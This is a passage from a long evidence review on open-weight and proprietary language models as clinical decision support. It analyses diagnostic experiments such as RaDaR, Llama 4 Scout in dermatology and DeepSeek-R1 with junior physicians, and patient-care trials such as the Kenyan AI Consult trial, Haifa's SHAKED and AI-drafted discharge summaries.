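| Peking Union, Beijing | 211 | 66.9% |
| Xuanwu, Beijing | 35 | 72.6% |
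| Xijing, Xi'an | 27 | 84.1% |
| KK Women's and Children's, Singapore | 61 | 48.1% |

At Peking Union, the general-purpose gpt-oss-120b scored 62.1% and the full DeepSeek-R1 61.8%. RaDaR's lead over gpt-oss-120b is about ten patients. This lead is less certain than it looks, because the reported margins of error cover only variation between repeated runs, not differences in which patients the hospital treated. The form of the input made a much bigger difference. RaDaR's score at Peking Union fell to 35.1% when it received a list of standardised symptom terms instead of the full notes.

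The next study tested whether RaDaR could have suggested the diagnosis sooner than the physicians did. The team gave it the records of 113 patients visit by visit and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses each time. RaDaR listed the final diagnosis before the physicians' first documented suspicion in 61% of patients and at the same visit in 26%, and it missed the diagnosis in 13%. The average lead was 1.87 months.

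Chen and colleagues also express this lead as 50% of the time between a patient's first visit to the hospital and the physicians' suspicion. That figure averages the percentages for individual patients, so a patient who waited a week counts as much as one who waited two years. The average wait was 5.78 months, and the lead of 1.87 months is 32% of that. Most of the delay came before the patients reached these hospitals. The wait averaged 46 months from the first symptom, and the lead is 4% of that.

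Even these months are only potential savings. The list could contain nine or ten wrong diagnoses at every visit, and the study does not show whether a physician would have picked out the right diagnosis or how many needless tests the wrong ones would have caused. Some physicians may also have suspected the disease before they wrote it down.

### The RaDaR trial

The randomised trial tested whether physicians can use such suggestions. Chen and colleagues enrolled 84 physicians from 28 Chinese hospitals, and 76 completed the trial. Each received five written cases from their own field (internal medicine, neurology or paediatrics). They first diagnosed the cases unaided, then tried again with either internet search alone or internet search and RaDaR.

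| | Search only (40 physicians) | Search and RaDaR (36 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy unaided | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Accuracy with assistance | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Minutes per case | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Wrong diagnoses held with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

The gain was 21.44 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 32), or about one more correct diagnosis in every five cases. The analysis leaves out the eight physicians who did not finish. If randomisation put 42 physicians in each arm, six of the eight were in the RaDaR arm. Even if all six had scored zero, that arm would still have averaged 42%, so the dropouts cannot account for the gain.

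The design of the comparison favours RaDaR. The trial barred physicians in the search-only arm from using any language model, so it does not show that RaDaR helps more than a general-purpose model would. The reviewers, who did not know which arm an answer came from, also counted "closely related" diagnoses as correct.

A more serious limitation is that every case involved a rare disease. Physicians working alone got only about one in eight right, which left much room for improvement. The model also specializes in rare diseases, and without any common diseases among the cases, the experiment could not show whether its suggestions would lead physicians to miss one.

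On an ordinary ward, RaDaR could cause enough misdiagnoses among other patients to cancel its benefit for those with rare diseases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease and RaDaR brings the full gain of 21.44 percentage points for them, or about 21 more correct diagnoses. If its suggestions also lead physicians to abandon a correct diagnosis in 2.4% of the other 900 patients, about 22 correct diagnoses are lost, which cancels the gain. If only ten of the 1,000 have a rare disease, a loss of about 0.2% among the rest is enough to cancel it. The trial could not measure this loss. Its result therefore applies only to patients whom physicians already suspect of having a rare disease, and a hospital could limit the model's intended use to them.

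RaDaR reduced the share of wrong diagnoses but increased the share of cases in which physicians were highly confident in a wrong diagnosis (last row of the table). Physicians with RaDaR gave 91 wrong diagnoses in 180 cases (51%) and were highly confident in 60 of them (33% of all cases). Those without it gave 144 wrong diagnoses in 200 cases (72%) and were highly confident in 39 of them (20% of all cases). The increase in confident errors deserves as much attention as the gain in accuracy, because a physician who is unsure is likely to order another test or ask a colleague, while one who is wrongly confident may do neither. Chen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, so another trial should confirm it.

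### How physicians respond to citations

Besides testing the models alone, Chanda and colleagues examined what physicians do with retrieved sources. They used Llama 4 Scout because a clinic could run it on its own computers and keep the version fixed.

The 46 participants came from 21 countries. All worked in dermatology, and 20 had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For every question, the physician chose an answer alone, then saw the model's answer with the passages it cited, and marked whether each passage supported that answer. The physician could then keep or change the first answer. This produced 736 decisions.

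| | Right after seeing the model's answer | Wrong after seeing it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong at first | 110 | 105 | 215 |

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% (521/736) to 82.6% (608/736). They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of 11.8 percentage points. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. No control group reviewed the questions a second time without a model, so an unknown part of the gain may come from having a second chance to answer.

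Two rates describe how well the physicians judged the advice, and both should ideally be 100%. Relative AI reliance (*a* in the formula above) is how often the physician switched to the model's answer when the physician was wrong at first and the model was right. Relative self-reliance (*k*) is how often the physician kept the right answer when the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The rest of the time, the physician over-relied on the model, giving up the right answer for the model's wrong one.

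| | At least one citation seemed to support the model | No citation seemed to | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 93/121 (76.9%) | 17/50 (34.0%) | 110/171 (64.3%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8/23 (34.8%) | 23/25 (92.0%) | 31/48 (64.6%) |

Physicians almost always kept their own correct answer when no citation seemed to support the model's wrong one, but they kept it in only eight of 23 cases when a citation did seem to support the model. In the other 15, the physician read a passage that looked relevant and changed to a wrong answer. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

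On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the model was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Checking the sources was therefore useful on average, but it made the remaining errors harder to catch.

The counts in the bottom row are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% is wide, from 17% to 53%. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing the model's answer, and those who already trusted the answer may have rated its sources more favorably. If so, their trust partly caused the apparent support rather than resulting from it. Chanda and colleagues propose settling this with an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant and contradictory sources.

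Over-reliance on wrong advice from the model accounts for 17 of the 23 cases in which physicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In the other six, the model had also given the correct answer, and physicians may have changed theirs because of second thoughts or a slip. Physicians rejected correct advice 61 times when their own answer was wrong, so they lost more than three times as many correct answers by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice.

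The counts also imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians would have done better by copying all of its answers, and would have reached 94% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's. This is not enough reason for hospitals to encourage copying, because a patient whose physician drops a correct diagnosis suffers a harm that the system caused, while one whose physician refuses good advice is no worse off than before the hospital bought the system. Physicians in this study dropped 4.4% of the answers they had right at first, which is above the 2.4% at which RaDaR's benefit disappeared in the example of 1,000 patients, although Llama's good advice more than made up for the loss here.

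### Junior physicians in intensive care and anaesthesia

The experiments with DeepSeek-R1 mostly involve physicians early in their careers, who have the most to gain. In *A large language model improves clinicians' diagnostic performance*, Wu, Huang and He (2025) recruited 32 critical care residents from six Chinese teaching hospitals and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups worked on the same 48 published cases, chosen because they were hard to diagnose, and could use references such as PubMed. One group also received DeepSeek-R1's written analysis of each case.

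The residents ranked the right diagnosis first in 13 of the 48 cases without DeepSeek-R1 (27%) and in 28 with it (58%). The median time per case fell from 32 minutes to 16 with the model. The model alone ranked the right diagnosis first in 29 cases. The assisted residents may have scored nearly the same as the model because they mostly adopted its first suggestion, but they may also have fixed some of its errors and added others. Each resident handled only about three cases, so differences between residents may also have influenced the result.

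Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and Effectiveness of DeepSeek in Assisting Diagnosis*, used real records instead of published puzzles. They gave three interns the history, examination findings, first laboratory tests and imaging for all 200 eligible patients admitted to an emergency intensive care unit in Guangzhou in 2023. The interns diagnosed 136 patients correctly on their own (68%) and 158 after reading DeepSeek-R1's output (79%). The model alone diagnosed 172 correctly (86%).

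Consecutive patients are a better sample than selected ones, but the study included only three physicians and did not randomise them. The timings are also puzzling. The interns needed 11.3 minutes per patient alone and 7.0 with the model, although with the model they were supposed to make their own diagnosis first and then read the output, which should have taken longer. The shorter time may cover only the second step, so a hospital should not rely on the 38% saving that the study reports.

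In *Bridging the experience gap*, Yang, Zhang and Wang (2026) randomly assigned 32 junior anaesthetists to plan the care of patients in 20 written scenarios with or without DeepSeek-R1. Their accuracy scores averaged 86.0 out of 100 with the model and 61.7 without it, while 16 senior anaesthetists scored 91.7. The model helped most with drugs and circulation and least with managing the airway, where success depends more on hands-on experience.

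The researchers had also planted an error in the advice for five of the 20 scenarios. Two were wrong doses, such as milligrams in place of micrograms. Two ignored a serious contraindication, and one misstated how long a muscle relaxant takes to work. The juniors noticed the wrong doses 11 times out of 32, the ignored contraindications nine times out of 32 and the timing error twice out of 16. Altogether they missed the planted errors 58 times out of 80.

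Despite this, the juniors with the model scored 90.3 out of 100 for safety. The five scenarios with planted errors made up a quarter of the marks, and the juniors missed nearly three-quarters of those errors. If each missed error had earned a zero, the safety score could not have exceeded 82, so the graders must have given substantial credit to plans from juniors who had missed an error. Some of those plans may have avoided the error by chance, but juniors can clearly get a high average safety score while failing to notice a dangerous dose. The paper reports that the senior anaesthetists caught about nine in ten of the errors, but it describes them as working without the model, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

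In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, DeepSeek-R1's diagnoses and reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy on brain scans from 74.6% to 90.6% and cut their reading time from 61 seconds to 53. Accuracy improved for every type of disease except bleeding around the brain, mainly because junior radiologists did not improve there. Such bleeding is one of the most urgent diagnoses in the set, and the overall average does not show this lack of improvement.

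Four of these experiments also scored the model alone on the same cases.

| Experiment | Physicians alone or with references | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 (proprietary) | 74% | 76% | 16 points above physicians without it |
| Chanda and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | 27% | 58% | 60% |
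| Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 79% | 86% |

The physicians who used a model never did better than the model alone. An article by the clinical reference service epocrates suggests that supervision by physicians may sometimes lower accuracy, and notes that experts distrust algorithms most. The 61 times that physicians rejected good advice in dermatology are consistent with that view. However, a written case contains only what the model can read. Physicians cannot look at the patient or ask another question, which is their main advantage, so these comparisons cannot show that a ward would be safer without their judgement.

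The three open-weight experiments in the table show much larger gains than the GPT-4 trial. Better models and less experienced physicians probably explain part of this. Another likely reason is that in at least two of the three, the researchers gave the model the whole case and passed its answer to the physicians, who did not have to question the model themselves. A hospital that wants similar results might do better to have its software send the relevant record to the model than to give physicians an empty chat window.

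### Who notices wrong advice

Juniors in the anaesthesia study mostly missed the planted errors, and training has not solved this problem. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, in which 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases after completing a 20-hour AI course that covered judging a model's output. Those who could consult accurate advice throughout scored 84.9%, and those whose advice was wrong in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. In one case, the patient had clear signs of myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle disease, but the planted advice was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal, and it cited a nerve test that was not in the case. Since everyone took the course, the trial cannot show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

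Evidence is mixed on whether experience protects physicians from bad AI advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which experienced primary care physicians remained as accurate as before when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to it more. An expert can compare an explanation with what they already know. But many of the dermatologists in the Llama study had long experience too, and they gave up most of their correct answers when a citation seemed to contradict them. Experience may protect physicians better against a convincing explanation than against what looks like an independent source.

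For *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026) interviewed physicians about their use of chatbots. Physicians can check a chatbot's answer against their own knowledge only when they could have answered the question anyway. They mostly consult a chatbot when they are unsure and have little knowledge to check its answer against.

Telling physicians that advice comes from a machine may not make them more cautious either. According to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty in a randomised study rated consultation advice written by AI as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed a human or an AI had written them. Equal trust is reasonable if the advice is equally good, but a specialist can usually examine the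 patient and notice what the referral letter left out. The earlier experiments with missing information suggest that models often fail to notice such omissions.

Seeing the results of bad advice may not stop physicians from relying on it. *Врачи продолжали доверять ошибочным подсказкам искусственного интеллекта* (Medical Insider, 2026) describes two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute with 223 physicians. The participants imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. A computer system classified each fictional patient as more or less likely to respond, and the physicians learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. Many kept following the classification even when the outcomes contradicted it, and in one experiment the participants failed to notice that the drug did nothing. According to DHInsights, the researchers caution that the effect may be weaker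 in practice, particularly in specialties that constantly adjust treatment. The system also differed from a language model in that it gave only a label, without an explanation.

### Why members of the public do worse

The largest experiment of this kind tested members of the public. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine facing one of ten medical situations at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. One group used the proprietary model GPT-4o, another used the open-weight Llama 3, and a third used the open-weight Command R+. A fourth group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search.

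The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3% when the researchers gave them the full description. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Participants without a model were significantly better than those with one at naming conditions and about equally good at choosing an action.

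In the transcripts, the models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because participants had left out important symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Participants were also barely better than chance at choosing among the conditions the models suggested. Only 34% of the suggested conditions were correct, compared with 39% of those that participants listed at the end. Small differences in wording could also change a model's advice. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

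Physicians should lose less information when describing a patient to a model. Ranji notes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that clinicians learn to summarise patients in a standard form, and that language models do best with cases presented in that form. Physicians also have more knowledge to help them choose among a model's suggestions. The collapse that Bean and colleagues found therefore does not show that the same would happen in hospitals. But most experiments with physicians began with a finished summary, so they provide little evidence of how much a hurried physician would leave out when typing a question.

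The study also bears on how hospitals test models, because a model's score on exam questions about the same conditions did not predict how well people would do with it. Models sometimes scored above 80% on the questions while their users' results were below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated ones played by another language model, the results were better than those of real people and only weakly related to them. This is a reason for caution about the simulated patients and hospital stays in the earlier tests.

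### Written cases, short exposure and no consequences

Nearly all of these experiments used written cases that the researchers had chosen, and the measured benefit depends heavily on that choice. The rare diseases in the RaDaR trial and the published puzzles in the critical care study left physicians a lot of room to improve. On simple cases, physicians would have less to gain but could still change a correct answer to a wrong one. The Llama study left out questions for which the search program found too little material, and it highlighted the relevant sentences in each source, which a hospital's system may not do.

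The share of wrong advice varies just as much. In the anaesthesia study, a quarter of the scenarios contained a planted error. If a hospital's model gives wrong advice in one case out of 50, its physicians will face fewer errors, but they may stop looking for them. An experiment with many errors can test whether physicians can notice them, but not whether they would stay alert through months of mostly good advice.

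The participants had little time to get used to the models. Each physician in the RaDaR trial handled five cases, and the session in the Llama study took 20 to 30 minutes. With practice, physicians might learn which kinds of question a model answers badly, or they might grow careless and lose some of their own skill. These experiments were too short to show which happens.

Finally, a wrong answer had no consequences for the participants. With a real patient, a physician might check a surprising suggestion more carefully, or might accept it faster because other patients are waiting. The cases also ended with the diagnosis. On a ward, the diagnosis leads to tests and treatment, and a later result may expose a mistake before it does harm. If a junior anaesthetist fails to notice that a dose in milligrams should be in micrograms, the patient may be harmed before anything exposes the mistake.

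## Trials in patient care

Only a trial in patient care can show whether patients fare better when their clinicians use a language model. Such trials are rare. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (2026) covered 4,609 studies up to late 2025, of which only 19 were randomised trials with real-world data, according to Sivanathan and colleagues.

### Trials of open-weight models

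No randomised trial of DeepSeek had measured patients' health by the end of November 2025. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* covers 353 original articles from that year and identifies two randomised trials in decision support and one in patient education. It reports that trials of outcomes relevant to patients were "notably absent" and rates only 24 of the 353 articles as high-quality evidence.

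A randomised trial need not involve patients. The study of DeepSeek-R1 with critical care residents was also randomised, but the residents worked on published cases.

One of the stronger studies in the review tested DeepSeek-V3 on 300 liver lesions from past patients and then on 126 lesions from a prospective group of new patients. Using a standard system for diagnosing liver cancer, the model classified the lesions more accurately than junior radiologists and about as accurately as senior ones. The study was a test of accuracy, and the review does not report any effect on the patients' treatment or survival.

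The review covers only DeepSeek, so it could not include trials of Llama, Qwen or Gemma, or any trial published after it. Until such a trial appears, hospitals that want evidence about patients' health have to rely on studies of proprietary models.

### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the strongest of these studies, which took place in 16 primary care clinics run by a private company, Penda Health, in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers provide most of the care in such clinics. They have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult.

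The tool, AI Consult, is part of the clinics' electronic record and uses OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4o. When an officer finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, and moves on, the software automatically sends the record so far to the model, without the patient's identifying details. The model returns an explanation and a signal, which is green for no concerns, yellow for a minor issue or red for a critical one. The officer can accept, change or ignore the advice.

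The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to a record system with the tool and 51 to the same system without it. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that all of a clinician's patients were in the same group. Randomising individual patients would not have worked well, because an officer who learns something from the tool with one patient will remember it with the next.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and two members of a panel of six family physicians judged each reported problem. Neither the callers nor the panel knew which patients' officers had the tool.

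Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and in 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because treatment failure was rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of risks. The best estimate is therefore that the tool prevented about a quarter of treatment failures, but the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

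### Why the raw rates and the adjusted ratio disagree

The raw rates are slightly worse with the tool, but the adjusted ratio is better. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain this reversal. It may be due to how patients were distributed. Each clinic had only about six officers, so by chance some clinics had most of their patients in one group. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

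If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw comparison mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of the clinic, which can reverse the result.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 24 of 3,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) | 64 of 4,000 (1.6%) |

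In each clinic, the tool cuts the failure rate by a quarter. But the overall failure rate is higher with the tool, because most of the patients who had it attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. The statistical model in the Kenyan trial mostly compares patients within the same clinic, which removes this distortion. The model also prevents a few very busy officers from dominating the result.

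The adjusted ratio is therefore the better guide, but it depends on rough estimates of how the clinics differ, because there were only 196 failures in all, or about 12 per clinic. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the common average.

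Missing patients add a little more doubt. The researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other, a difference of 32 in a trial with about 100 failures per group. They also left out 254 patients who had seen several officers from the same group.

The size of the trial matters more. The researchers planned it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. The failure rate without the tool was exactly the 2% they had planned for, although they attribute the trial's limited precision partly to a lower rate than they expected. The problem was their assumption that a tool could halve that rate. If the tool prevented a quarter of failures, a trial of this size had about a one-in-three chance of reaching statistical significance.

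The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths), and independent reviewers attributed none to the tool. The adjusted odds ratio for death or admission was 0.77, with a confidence interval of 0.30 to 1.94. The trial therefore found no sign of serious harm, but it could not rule out a substantial increase in deaths or admissions.

### Better notes, and alerts that officers only half followed

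The tool improved the records. The expert panel rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the recorded diagnosis, 68% higher for completeness and 71% higher for the treatment plan. However, officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be only in the notes and not in the care patients received.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate, 424 as mostly so and 40 as neutral. It rated 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 as clearly so, a total of 4.2%. The panel then judged whether the officers had been right to follow or reject the advice.

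| Officer's response to the red alert | Alerts | Response justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it in part | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |
| All | 1,000 | 284 (28.4%) |

The overall figure of 28.4% is low almost entirely because officers ignored some or all of an alert that the panel considered sound. In the dermatology experiment with Llama 4 Scout, physicians also lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

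The 71.6% rate of unjustified responses does not measure how often care was bad. The panel worked from documents, while the officer knew whether the patient could afford a test or had already refused a drug. Some red alerts also concern gaps in the record, such as missing vital signs, and filling only some of these gaps does not necessarily harm the patient.

Officers also followed bad advice. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a separate safety study of decision support in sixteen Kenyan clinics, which found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. Nearly half of these were for inappropriate medicines, and almost a third left out a critical diagnosis. Officers adopted the harmful advice fully or partly in 59% of cases, though follow-up found no harm to patients. In the trial, officers followed 77% of red alerts at least in part. The samples differ, but the two figures suggest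 that officers were only somewhat less likely to follow harmful advice than advice in general.

### Fewer errors, but no clear benefit to patients

An earlier study in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared care with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. The tool also used GPT-4o at that time. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, as well as 32% fewer errors in history-taking and 10% fewer in the choice of tests.

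Several of the study's authors came from OpenAI, which owns GPT-4o. As with the trial's ratings of notes, reviewers who saw only the record may have mistaken better documentation for fewer errors. Reviews by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, showed a larger reduction in treatment errors (22%) than the physicians' reviews did. A hospital that uses a language model to evaluate its own tool could overestimate the benefit in the same way.

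In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinicians did not, a difference that chance could explain.

The study's error rates help explain why. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. Combined with the percentages above, these figures imply that reviewers found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and a treatment error in about 55%. If more than half of patients receive some wrong treatment and only about 4% say they are not feeling better, most of those who receive wrong treatment recover despite it.

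This limits what any reduction in errors could achieve. The Kenyan trial had about 20 treatment failures per 1,000 patients without the tool. Suppose errors caused half of them, and the tool prevented 15% of errors. It would prevent 1.5 failures per 1,000 patients (20 × 0.5 × 0.15). Even if errors caused every failure, it would prevent only three per 1,000, fewer than the ten the trial was designed to detect.

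By this reasoning, the trial would probably have found no significant effect even if the earlier study was entirely right about errors. The calculation assumes that the errors the tool prevents are about as harmful as the rest. If red alerts pick out the dangerous errors, as they are meant to, the benefit would be larger. The trial's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. This could be because the tool catches the worst errors, or it could be chance.

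Mild illness is one reason errors seldom led to failures. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care get better without treatment. So even a large improvement in clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

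Decision support may have more effect in serious illness. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of many kinds of AI, cites an American study of 6,848 pneumonia patients in which decision support was associated with 38% lower odds of death within 30 days. This suggests that better decisions can measurably improve outcomes when many patients are at risk of dying, though it is not evidence about language models.

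The follow-up was also too short to detect some benefits. Two weeks is long enough to see whether an infection clears up, but not whether diagnosing high blood pressure early prevents a stroke. However, a longer trial would not necessarily have found more benefit, because officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% for officers without it. Of the newly diagnosed patients, 17.4% started treatment when the officer had the tool, compared with 23.5% when the officer did not. Neither difference was statistically significant.

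Several other specific decisions did not improve either. Among the feverish patients it assessed, the panel judged antibiotic use appropriate in 42% of those seen with the tool and 46% of those seen without it. Malnourished children were no more likely to receive a diagnosis with the tool, and officers prescribed malaria drugs without a positive test about as often in both groups. Some of these groups were small, but if the tool had changed care as much as it changed the notes, at least some of these results would probably have favoured it.

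Spending was an exception. Antibiotics cost $0.15 less per patient with the tool, while the model cost about $0.04 per patient to run. The researchers chose this comparison after the trial, and the $0.04 excludes the cost of building and maintaining the system.

The tool's advice can benefit patients only if clinicians follow it, and they fully followed fewer than one in five red alerts. Korom and colleagues found that the tool's effect on errors grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use it. The trial added no incentives or enforcement because the researchers wanted to know how the tool works in ordinary use.

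The comparison group may also have benefited from the tool. Penda had introduced an earlier version of AI Consult in February 2024, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. During the later study, clinicians with the tool saw the share of visits with a red first assessment fall from 45% to 35%, apparently because they learned to avoid the problems it flagged. Some officers in the trial's comparison group had probably learned the same lessons before the trial began. Officers in that group also worked alongside colleagues who had the tool, and a wrong setting briefly gave some of them access to it.

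The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations. Treatment failures were rare enough to explain the lack of a significant result, and resolving the question using rarer outcomes, such as death, would take more than 100,000 patients. But decisions about antibiotics, malaria and blood pressure did not change, so the tool probably improved documentation more than treatment.

### A tool that emergency physicians stopped opening

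AI Consult runs automatically because Penda had found that clinicians often did not ask for advice. An emergency department in Haifa had the same problem with SHAKED, a system that Rambam Health Care Campus developed itself. *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026) explains that SHAKED analyses patients' histories, symptoms and laboratory results, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and warns physicians about patients who could deteriorate.

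*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes SHAKED as built on multiple language models. The published summaries do not name the models, so it is unclear whether any are open-weight. The study was an early-stage evaluation of how the system works in practice, and it did not randomise patients.

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a study that followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel units, one with SHAKED and one without. Expert reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units. Specialist consultations took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with SHAKED, but this difference could have been due to chance.

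Over the four weeks, physicians' use of the system fell from 68% of opportunities to 30%. The odds that a physician would open it also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. A physician with an even chance of opening it in the first hour would have about a 7% chance eight hours later (odds of 0.72⁸, or 0.07). Physicians were most likely to use it for radiology consultations, where the odds were about three times as high.

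Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, which can explain lower use late in a shift but not lower use in the fourth week than in the first, unless the shifts became longer. More likely, the novelty wore off, or physicians found that they seldom learned anything new from the advice. The figure of 99 out of 100 does not contradict this, because an output can be appropriate and still be useless to an experienced physician.

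The hospital's own figures are more favourable than the controlled study's. According to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), the developers say that in six months SHAKED shortened the time to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes. The study found no difference in length of stay and a much smaller, uncertain difference in consultation time. Waiting times in an emergency department also depend on staffing, the season and the number of free beds, so a comparison with a parallel unit is more reliable than a comparison with the past.

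The hospital also describes individual successes. In one case, SHAKED warned physicians that a 13-year-old boy with muscle pain might have a severe potassium deficiency, which can stop the heart. Such a case shows that the system can help, but successes alone don't show how often it raises false alarms or misses similar patients.

### Studies of discharge summaries and history-taking

A London study of discharge summaries produced the most favourable result for a language model, although it did not affect any patient's care. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that researchers used OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4o mini to draft summaries of past admissions to five hospital sites. Practising physicians checked 645 of these drafts and 649 summaries written by clinicians against the full records.

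The physicians were 22.2 percentage points more likely to approve a draft from the model with minor edits or none. They scored the potential harm from missing or incorrect information at 3 or higher for 26.2% of the model's drafts and 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. For follow-up plans and requests to other doctors, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%.

These results reflect the quality of clinicians' summaries as much as the model's. Doctors write summaries in a hurry, and any tool that reads the whole record has an advantage. More than a quarter of the model's drafts still had a potential harm score of at least 3, so the comparison does not support sending them out unchecked. In practice, a doctor would review each draft, which could make it safer than either version in the study, but a tired doctor might sign it unread. The study did not test physician review. Half of the patients had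 also stayed three days or less, so their records were probably short.

Google tested its proprietary system AMIE with real patients before urgent primary care appointments in Boston. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that 98 of 114 enrolled patients completed both the chat and the visit. Physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one for the preset safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six chats. AMIE made up one statement. Doctors read the transcript before 44 of the visits and considered it useful preparation for 33 of them.

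The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it. None of the 98 chats was stopped for safety reasons, but the true rate of such stops could still be about 3%. The patients were carefully selected. Sivanathan and colleagues note that clinic staff had already ruled out a need for emergency care, and that each patient had a single main complaint, spoke English and used a computer. The result supports further testing of AMIE on similar patients, but provides little evidence about patients who are confused, have several illnesses or don't realise how sick they are.

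### What might carry over to an open-weight model

The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o from May 2025, which is far from the best model available in December 2026. On the Chinese licensing exam, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 had already outscored GPT-4o by a wide margin in 2025. A hospital could therefore choose an open-weight model with at least as much medical knowledge as GPT-4o. Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult so that another model could replace GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues have published the model's full instructions.

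Replacing the model would still produce a different tool. Penda set the thresholds for green, yellow and red mainly through written definitions and examples. In early tests, the tool gave so many red alerts about incomplete histories that Penda had to relax the criteria. Another model could interpret the same instructions more strictly or more loosely. Open-weight models from 2024 rarely adjusted their caution correctly when the instructions stated how serious a missed case was. A hospital would therefore have to set the thresholds again and count the alerts before clinicians saw any.

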